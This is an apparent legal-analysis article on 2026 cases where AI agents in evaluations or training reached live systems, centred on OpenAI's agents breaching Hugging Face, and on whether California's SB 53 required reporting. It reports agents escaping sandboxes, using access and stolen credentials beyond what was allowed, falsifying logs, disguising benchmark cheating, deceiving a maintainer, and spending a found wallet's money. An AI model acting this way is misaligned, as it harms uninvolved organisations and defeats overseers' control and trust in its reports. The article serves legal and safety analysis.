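# How the law treats AI systems that escape testing and affect live systems

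## How AI tests can reach live systems, and which laws may apply

Companies that build AI systems test them before release, and some of those tests measure how well a system can break into computers. In 2026, several of these tests and some training runs affected computers and people unconnected with them. Between 21 July and 4 August, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic and a British government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), each disclosed such an event. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared the three in August, and OpenAI disclosed further cases in the autumn. The relevant laws range from recent AI safety statutes to computer crime offences dating from the 1980s. Which laws apply depends heavily on how the system got outside its test or training environment and what stage it had reached between training and public release.

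In March 2026, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that ROME, an experimental system in training, had diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Bloch's *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* discusses this case alongside OpenAI's. ROME used computing power that Alibaba had allotted to it, whereas the systems in the later cases reached other people's property.

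### Agents, evaluations and test environments

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. A person decides what to do with the text a chatbot produces, but an agent can take many steps, such as installing software, opening accounts and sending messages, without anyone approving each one. Much of the legal difficulty arises because the agent's actions can be far removed from the instruction a person gave.

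An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluations of hacking ability are often "capture-the-flag" challenges. The testers hide secret information, the flag, on another machine in a network, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company leaves these challenges open-ended and prescribes no method. Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 challenges, and has added others as its models improved. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are networks built to imitate real ones.

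In all these exercises, the testers tell the agent to attack. This ordinarily raises no legal problem, because the target belongs to the testers or its owner has agreed. An agent that attacks a stranger's machine may be using the same methods for the same purpose, but without the owner's consent.

Testers therefore run agents in a test environment, or sandbox, meant to limit what they can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions and restrict their effect on the outside world. Models sometimes need extra software, so OpenAI let them fetch it through an internal service that was connected to the internet, which left an opening in the isolation. Live systems are computer systems beyond the sandbox, in real use by people or organisations outside the test.

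Developers usually release their models with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous use. They switch these off for hacking evaluations, because a test with the filters on would partly measure the filters. OpenAI (2026) ran its July evaluation without them to estimate the models' maximum ability. AISI wanted to reproduce what a capable human attacker could do (*Incident Report*, 2026). The results help a developer decide which protections a model needs before public release.

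The three organisations removed different protections. OpenAI's models were also less likely to refuse hacking requests. Anthropic's ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. AISI, which tests other companies' models, had permission as a trusted partner to disable the developers' classifiers. Anthropic acknowledged that testing without release safeguards is safe only if the containment holds, and said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. A regulator or court can examine the human decision to remove protections, whatever the agent did afterwards. AISI described its settings as common practice in the field. Following common practice often helps a defendant accused of carelessness, but it is not decisive.

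### Three routes to the outside

An AI agent can reach live systems by breaking out of its test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models were being tested without direct internet access, but they got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in internal software. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to their test.

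The environment can also have a connection that nobody intended. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environment. The models had no barrier to defeat, and they gained access to the live systems of three organisations.

AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. The most serious case was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to win its maintainer's approval. No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox.

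Lowenstein Sandler warned against treating the three events as one, since each calls for a different remedy and creates a different pattern of liability. After a breakout, the argument will be about how strong the barrier was and what the developer knew about its models' ability to defeat it. After a mistaken connection, the question is whether the developer or the contractor was responsible for checking. If the tester granted access, the questions are what limits it set and how closely it watched the test. AISI acknowledged that it had not specifically instructed the agents to stay away from real people and had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran.

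The route also affected who noticed and when. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems and announced it five days before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility. AISI's security team picked up unusual traffic within four days of the first activity. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but the company found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 past runs. Legal deadlines for giving notice often start when an organisation learns of an event, so they may never start for an event that nobody detects.

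Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. That is a fair account of the open connection, but it fits the conduct of one model, Opus 4.7, less well. In four runs against the same company, the model's recorded reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but that recognition never led it to stop. A claimant or an investigator would want to know separately how the models got online and what they did there.

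OpenAI's later disclosures are harder to sort by route. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company's public list had grown to 19 incidents by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. Two cases outside the hacking evaluations involved websites that anyone could visit. Agents left more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that another agent obtained both public and non-public files from the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. The agents' internet access was only part of the problem in these cases, since a person may lawfully visit a public website and still have no right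 to take over its pages or open its private files.

OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted agent activity, a figure from TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The main cases of 2026 are these:

| Date of activity | Organisation running the agent | Route | Who it affected | Source |
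|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic, with Irregular | Mistaken connection | Three organisations | Anthropic |
| May to June | OpenAI | Unwanted edits to a public website | The German wiki DseWiki | Stanciuc |
| June | OpenAI | Entry to private files through a public website | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Coker |
| July | OpenAI | Breakout | Hugging Face, and account holders on other services | OpenAI |
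| 25 to 28 July | AISI | Access granted on purpose | A software maintainer and other users of the code-sharing site GitHub | AISI |

### From training to release

A model passes through several stages, and legal rules often cover some stages but not others. In training, the developer adjusts the model, in part by rewarding it for success at tasks. Training can already involve an agent acting on real computers, as the ROME case showed. Evaluation measures the result of training. Internal use is the developer's use of its own model within the company, whether or not the public can also use it. For example, OpenAI uses models to grade the work of other models, and on 6 October one of these graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings, as Forlini recounts. The last stage is release to customers.

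Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is released, an exclusion known as the research exemption. The Act calls release "placing on the market", which means first making a system or model available in the EU in the course of business. The frontier AI laws of US states instead impose duties on a "frontier developer", a company that trains models above a set amount of computation, so they can apply to a company before it sells anything.

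A single incident can involve models at different stages of release. The Hugging Face intrusion involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's commercial line, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If a developer takes a model that is already on sale back into the laboratory and removes its filters, it is unclear whether the exemption for pre-market testing still applies. AISI pointed out that the models it tested were not commercially available in the configuration it used, but a legal definition may depend only on the model. AISI had also neither trained nor sold the models, and a duty on developers or providers may not apply to an outside tester.

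The causes of an incident can also predate the test in which it occurs. OpenAI found that agents had started exchanging messages without permission during training runs in May and June, and did so more often as one run progressed. Agents did the same during the July evaluation, when they worked together against Hugging Face. An inquiry limited to the evaluation would miss decisions the company made weeks earlier.

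### Four legal questions

Any one of these events can raise the questions of whether someone must report it, whether someone breached a safety duty, whether someone committed a crime, and who pays for the damage. Different bodies of law govern these questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

Reporting duties depend on how a statute defines a reportable incident. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report a "critical safety incident", while the EU AI Act requires providers to report a "serious incident", which it defines by a list of harms. A definition based on harm can exclude a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. AISI found in its investigation that no real-world harm had resulted, but it said that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on individuals' vigilance.

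Companies can disclose more than the law requires. In September OpenAI set itself a limit of six business days to disclose straightforward cases, twelve for cases that need a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases that involve third parties. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, told Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards existed. Statutory duties apply regardless of such standards. Under a voluntary procedure, the company itself decides what to disclose. OpenAI's decisions had already drawn criticism, and in September the company acknowledged that it had not made the wiki episode public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

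Safety duties concern what a developer did before anything went wrong. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra duties on providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models. A developer can breach such a duty without hurting anyone, and can still cause harm after meeting it. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that its incidents happened because its security controls were insufficient and its models had advanced faster than it expected. To a regulator, weak controls would suggest a breach, while a surprising gain in ability is the sort of fact a developer would cite in its defence.

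Criminal law is harder to apply, because most computer crimes require intention, knowledge or recklessness. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot stand trial, so a prosecutor would need to show that a human being had that state of mind or attribute it to a company. Lowenstein Sandler considered the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, potentially relevant to the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. It added that an agent's apparent understanding of its situation could be relevant to whether the harm was foreseeable and the supervision adequate, but would not by itself settle any question of legal intent. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* examines the same problem under Australian criminal and privacy law.

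Those affected may seek compensation through contract, negligence or product liability. A contract claim is the quickest where it is available. GitHub confirmed that AISI's agents had violated its terms of service, and Lowenstein Sandler thought that breach of such terms might be the most immediate legal claim. But many of those affected, including the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive, had no contract with the tester. They must rely on negligence or product liability, and they must show a loss.

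Whoever brings a case will need records. The organisation under scrutiny usually holds the most useful ones, but even these can be incomplete. Anthropic had its models' full reasoning, while AISI had only summaries from the developers' systems. AISI's agent also edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless after someone challenged its code.

The four answers can differ widely even in a small case from OpenAI's list. On 26 June, during testing, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it to complete a task. Forlini quotes the model's recorded reasoning, which includes doubt about whether it had permission and then treats the money as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September. The event falls far short of a "catastrophic risk" under US state laws, which set the threshold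 at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind. Any duty to report would have to rest on another part of those laws. A person who spent a stranger's money on that reasoning might well face a criminal charge, but here no person chose to spend it. The wallet's owner could claim the amount of the payment, if the owner ever learned who had made it. The safety question is whether OpenAI should have prevented a model under test from spending money it found online, and whether it should have noticed the payment sooner.

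## OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion probably has the fullest public record of the 2026 incidents. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the attacker, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, released a 91-page study of the agents' behaviour the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of what the public knows about decisions inside OpenAI still comes from OpenAI.

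### The test and its missing safeguards

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking evaluation of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a specified weakness and must exploit that weakness and retrieve a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the instructions limited each agent to the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents therefore had permission to attack only an assigned target, by one method, and not other companies' systems.

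METR reported that the benchmark's developers estimate 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible as set. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI concluded that its models rarely gave up and often turned to forbidden methods as they kept working.

Besides the filters that OpenAI had deliberately switched off, the agents lacked the standing instructions built into its commercial products, the second model that reviews risky actions, and any monitoring of their written reasoning. The purpose of the test does not explain the lack of monitoring very well, since monitoring an agent need not weaken it. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging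 Face. In later experiments, it found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI meant the agents to have no direct internet access and no contact with one another. In July it called the test environment "highly isolated". The August report describes controls that balanced security against usefulness, given what the company understood about the threat at the time. The August description is closer to what a court would examine, because it presents the remaining gap as one OpenAI had weighed and accepted.

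Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model that carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR attributed about 95 percent of the agents involved to this model and 5 percent to the commercial one, GPT-5.6 Sol. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production machine, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

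On 21 July, OpenAI called the research model a "pre-release model", but on 28 July it described the model as an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. The difference could matter under laws that depend on whether a model is on its way to market. Counts of the models involved also differ. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited a Bloomberg count of three, while the later technical report names two. The technical report also describes another internal model, related to OpenAI's next release, Astra, but places that model's activity inside OpenAI's own network on 19 July.

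### From the first warnings to OpenAI's admission

The dates below follow the technical report, the most detailed post-mortem from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to reach the internet through an internal software service, and fails |
| 13 May | An agent in training uses a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission; at about this time an internal team notices unauthorised access and messages |
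| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights over the internal service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 5 July | The agents' activity knocks the service offline, and responders find the administrator-level compromise |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online and reports the flaw to the software's developer, JFrog |
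| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 9 July | Agents take control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July | Agents extract secrets from Hugging Face's production systems and run their own code there |
| 12 July | Agents reach administrator-level control across several groups of Hugging Face machines |
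| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own network leads staff to start stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

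Accounts differ on how long the intrusion lasted. Hugging Face first described movement through its systems "over a weekend", and KQED described a matter of hours. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The reconstruction probably starts two days earlier than OpenAI's account because it drew on logs from an outside machine that the agents used as a staging post. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11 to 13 July. By OpenAI's dates, the agents were inside those systems for a little over two days.

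Accounts also differ on when the breakout began. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*, citing Reuters, put it at around 9 July, a day after the first successful connection in OpenAI's technical report. The summary OpenAI published on 26 August lists the rebuilt service under 8 July, but the technical report has it running on 6 July. If the technical report is right, the repair held for about two days.

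The intrusion ended without any action by OpenAI. METR found that a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Activity continued inside OpenAI's research network until 19 July, when agents gained full administrator control of a group of machines there.

### What the agents took and what the response cost

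In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still checking whether the breach had affected customers or partners. According to OpenAI's much more specific August report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company's private network and its staff messaging system. They also took a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Some private data ended up in public Hugging Face repositories, in one case after an agent encrypted it.

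Besides copying material, the agents modified a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the proposal was closed without entering the company's software. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and verified that the software it distributes was clean. The main risk to its users was therefore a loss of confidentiality, and Hugging Face advised them to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

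Hugging Face staff worked around the clock to close the flaws, rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials, and the company hired outside forensic specialists. It rebuilt around a third of its IT network, according to a BBC report reprinted by Hiru News. Filters on commercial AI models blocked its requests for help analysing the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own computers.

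Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure what this work cost. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and to provide $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. He proposed that sum for the wider community's defence, so it is a poor guide to the company's losses. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to provide the computing power when eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* appeared. OpenAI did give Hugging Face access to its restricted programme for cyber defenders. Delangue has said that the company will not sue, according to Hiru News, but he insists that such attacks are crimes and should remain so.

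### Modal's customer

Seetharaman, Satter and Cai reported for Reuters on 28 July that, besides Hugging Face, the agents had compromised a customer of Modal, a New York company that rents out computing power. The customer was running an application for CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym. An agent broke in on 9 July to look for any solution left behind by somebody else's test run. It found nothing useful, but agents then used the application as a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

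Modal's platform was not at fault. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) that the customer had published an access point that required no login and let anyone on the internet run code in its test environments. OpenAI accepts that the access point was open, but adds in its report that the agent also exploited the application to gain full control of the customer's container, the sealed-off space where the application ran. A lawyer would treat these two steps separately, because the customer's mistake may bear on whether the first use was unauthorised, but it is much harder to read an open access point as permission to take over the container or to attack a third company from it.

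The customer's position is also awkward because it was a victim of OpenAI's agents, but its own lapse let them use its systems to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI has published little about the customer's losses.

Agents also used exposed credentials to enter other people's accounts. OpenAI said on 28 July that the Hugging Face incident involved four such accounts, each on a different service. The agents used one as a relay and staging post and another for storage, and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage to those services. The account holders had no part in the test, and some may not have known about it until OpenAI's review.

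### What the outside investigators could examine

METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research works on AI safety. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The three visitors also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but used free computing credits it valued at roughly $400,000.

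OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune gave it as 7 to 13 July, and almost all of the material dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the warning signs in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own network. The investigators agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and the influence of the benchmark.

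They also agreed not to investigate:

- the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards
- the extent of the security compromise
- the effectiveness of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their study, though METR stated that, except where the text says otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stood by its findings but acknowledged that its wish to keep companies willing to invite outsiders had affected some judgement calls in drafting.

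The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the records because they were so long. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the records, and all of the falsified entries appeared to be small experiments. A court that received such records as evidence would need someone to explain which entries it could trust.

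Within these limits, the study is strong evidence of what the agents did. It found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack. It provides much less evidence about whether OpenAI behaved reasonably, the question most relevant to a negligence claim or a safety regulator. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI had known, and when, was still an open question. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation, and the terms METR accepted do not bind him.

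### Knowledge, intention, harm and discovery

The strongest evidence of what OpenAI knew comes from the six weeks or so before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, the on-call staff knew that agents in an ExploitGym run were exchanging messages and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network, but they let the run continue. By 5 July, responders knew that someone or something had taken administrator control of that service. OpenAI then repaired the flaws it had found and believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

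OpenAI's defence is that this knowledge was scattered. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered, and the agents broke out on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw. This is a fair answer to a charge that OpenAI foresaw the attack on Hugging Face, but a weaker one to a charge of carelessness, because the company had already seen agents in the same evaluation defeat its controls and had restarted the work within two days of the repair. OpenAI's August technical report concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but its August summary uses "should have", which a claimant alleging carelessness would quote.

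The record is clearer on intention. OpenAI intended its models to attack software inside the test and to run without filters. Nothing published suggests that anyone at the company wanted them to enter Hugging Face's systems or knew that they were doing so. Intent and knowledge matter a great deal for criminal liability. The agents' reasoning is separate from the company's intent. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others refused to take part. In July OpenAI said the models had been seeking the test solutions, but METR later found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's scoring never included the check they were trying to defeat, and the intrusion did not improve their results.

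The known harms are stolen data and credentials, the work of rebuilding, and the misuse of other people's accounts. There are no reports of injury or of damage on the scale that state AI laws call catastrophic. A California official told legislators in August that the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The privacy harm is harder to measure because copied data can resurface long after an intrusion ends.

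Hugging Face found the intrusion first, through its own AI-assisted monitoring. When it went public, it did not know whose model was responsible, and OpenAI enquired on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The alert two days later concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had stored and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026) highlighted this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. A forum post, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, gives a different version, in which OpenAI "supposedly" learned of the attack from an FBI call on 18 or 19 July. OpenAI's detailed account is the better evidence unless a record of such a call emerges. By OpenAI's account, it told Hugging Face whose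 agents were responsible a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

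## California, New York and Illinois: when a frontier AI incident must be reported

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents to the state, but only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. In August a state official said that the intrusion had not met the law's reporting threshold. The intrusion clearly fell outside three of the law's four categories of incident. Whether it fell within the fourth, which concerns deception, is debatable, and most of the evidence on that question came out after the official spoke.

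### Who must report, and to whom

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, has heavier duties. Neither definition requires the model to be released, so if the training of OpenAI's research model passed the threshold, the law covered that model even though the company never meant to sell it.

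An outside tester such as AISI has no duty to report because it did not train a model. The model's developer might have to report, because its duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and that phrase does not limit the duty to tests the developer ran itself.

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* also accepts reports from the public. A report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. *When Reporting an AI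 Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), by the legal researchers Arnold and Llerena, argues that such a report would leave out most of what a government needs to know, including how the developer detected the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings.

Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an anonymized annual summary. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the public about an incident, or even the company whose systems its model entered.

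A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

### The four categories of critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or a change to them or theft of them, where the result is death or bodily injury
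- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and also "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

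Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. The weights category does not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody has reported an injury. Even the theft of OpenAI's most capable model would fall outside it unless someone were hurt as a result. SB 53's whistleblower protections define the category more broadly, to include thefts of weights that damage property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but does not affect what a company must report.

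The catastrophic harm category depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

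The agents' conduct fits this definition well, since they attacked another company without oversight and escaped OpenAI's control, but the scale of the losses does not. No published estimate puts Hugging Face's losses near $1 billion, and even the $100 million of computing power that its chief executive requested is a tenth of that. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage under the Act.

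SB 53 does not define "loss of control". By any ordinary meaning, OpenAI lost control of agents that spent more than two days inside another company's systems without its knowledge. But this category, too, requires death or bodily injury, so a large intrusion that injured nobody is not reportable, even though a small accident in which an uncontrolled model injured one person would be.

The Legislature did have events of this kind in mind. Its findings list hacking by AI and loss of control among the dangers, and describe reporting as a way for the government to respond when threatening capabilities emerge. The Act also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A court could rely on that requirement to settle an unclear phrase, but it could hardly ignore the words "death or bodily injury". The requirement is more useful in the deception category, where the wording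 is unclear.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, since the models had bypassed its restrictions and then tried to complete its test with stolen information. They thought it equally possible that the models had simply used every means available. No public information at that point showed whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

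The August reports filled part of that gap. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had exchanged secret messages, faked parts of their logs and tried to make their cheating look legitimate. An agent that disguises its cheating is trying to mislead whoever reads the results, in this case OpenAI. This is much better evidence of deception than anyone outside the company had in July.

The evidence is weaker that the agents used deception "to subvert the controls or monitoring". They defeated OpenAI's network controls by exploiting software flaws, which is more like breaking a lock than lying. They did use stolen credentials, but this misled Hugging Face, not OpenAI. The falsified log entries appeared to be small experiments, and OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning during the test. The scoring system might count as a control, but it never contained the check the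 agents were trying to defeat.

The attorney general could reply that a deceptive technique need not succeed. The phrase describes the purpose of the deception, and an agent can try to subvert monitoring that turns out not to exist. A court would then have to decide from a model's recorded reasoning whether it had that purpose. This task is unfamiliar to courts, but the records are detailed enough for a court to try.

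### Does the law exclude evaluations?

SB 53 excludes safety evaluations only in its deception category, so a developer would have to report a test in which a model escaped control and injured someone. Two news outlets described the exclusion more broadly. KQED reported in July that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the law as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

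Even within the deception category, the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. Researchers test for this by giving a model an opportunity to mislead its supervisors and seeing whether it does. Without the exclusion, a developer might have to report the expected results of its own experiments.

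Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion narrowly because ExploitGym had a different purpose. They reasoned that OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking ability in a controlled setting and, as far as they knew, had not contemplated an attack on a real company. METR later reported that the instructions confined each agent to its assigned weakness, which supports their reading.

Arnold and Llerena have the stronger argument, and OpenAI probably could not rely on the exclusion alone. KQED's reading has some merit, because OpenAI removed the filters to see how well its models could defeat computer security, and the agents did so, though not against the security OpenAI had assigned to them. That explains the hacking but does little to explain the secret messages or the false log entries. It also does not apply to the events of May, when the agents that tried to reach the internet were in training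 runs, not an evaluation.

### Materially increased catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena think the last element of the deception category is the hardest to satisfy. They accept that the ability to hack without human help makes an AI system more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI models. The intrusion caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the definition.

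However, the statutory wording concerns risk and does not require any damage. A lawyer for the state could argue that agents able to take control of Hugging Face's machines might have done far greater harm to a hospital network or a power company. On that view, the intrusion was a near miss that revealed a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 does not say what baseline an increase in risk should be measured against. The increase is easy to show if the baseline is what the government and the public knew in June. If it is what OpenAI already believed, the company could answer that it expected its models to be strong hackers and was running the test for that reason. That answer would be hard to reconcile with its statement to Fried and Sabin that its models had advanced faster than it expected. The phrase "in a manner that" also ties the increased risk to the deception, so hacking skill alone may not be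 enough, and a few experimental log entries show little about the danger of mass casualties.

A duty to report under the deception category is arguable but unlikely on the published evidence. It would be more likely if OpenAI's unpublished records showed that agents deliberately misled its staff to keep the attack going.

The 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, but SB 53 does not define discovery. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, and a deadline counted from that day would have expired on 4 August. If the incident is the deception, the period arguably began only when OpenAI learned of the falsified records. In either case, the developer first decides in private whether there is an incident to report. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because reporting is supposed to prompt an investigation, yet a developer often cannot tell whether its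 model was deceptive or the risk had grown until someone has investigated.

### The August hearing and the attorney general's lawsuit

Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that, in the agency's view, the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The evidence of falsified logs became public 16 days later, when OpenAI and METR published their findings. A Cal OES spokesperson has since defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

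Snow's statement is an official opinion and does not bind a court. Cal OES receives and reviews reports, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty. A company that relied on the statement would still have a good argument that it had acted reasonably.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, replied that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed. She added that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The confidentiality rules make compliance hard to check, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company had nothing to report or failed to report an incident.

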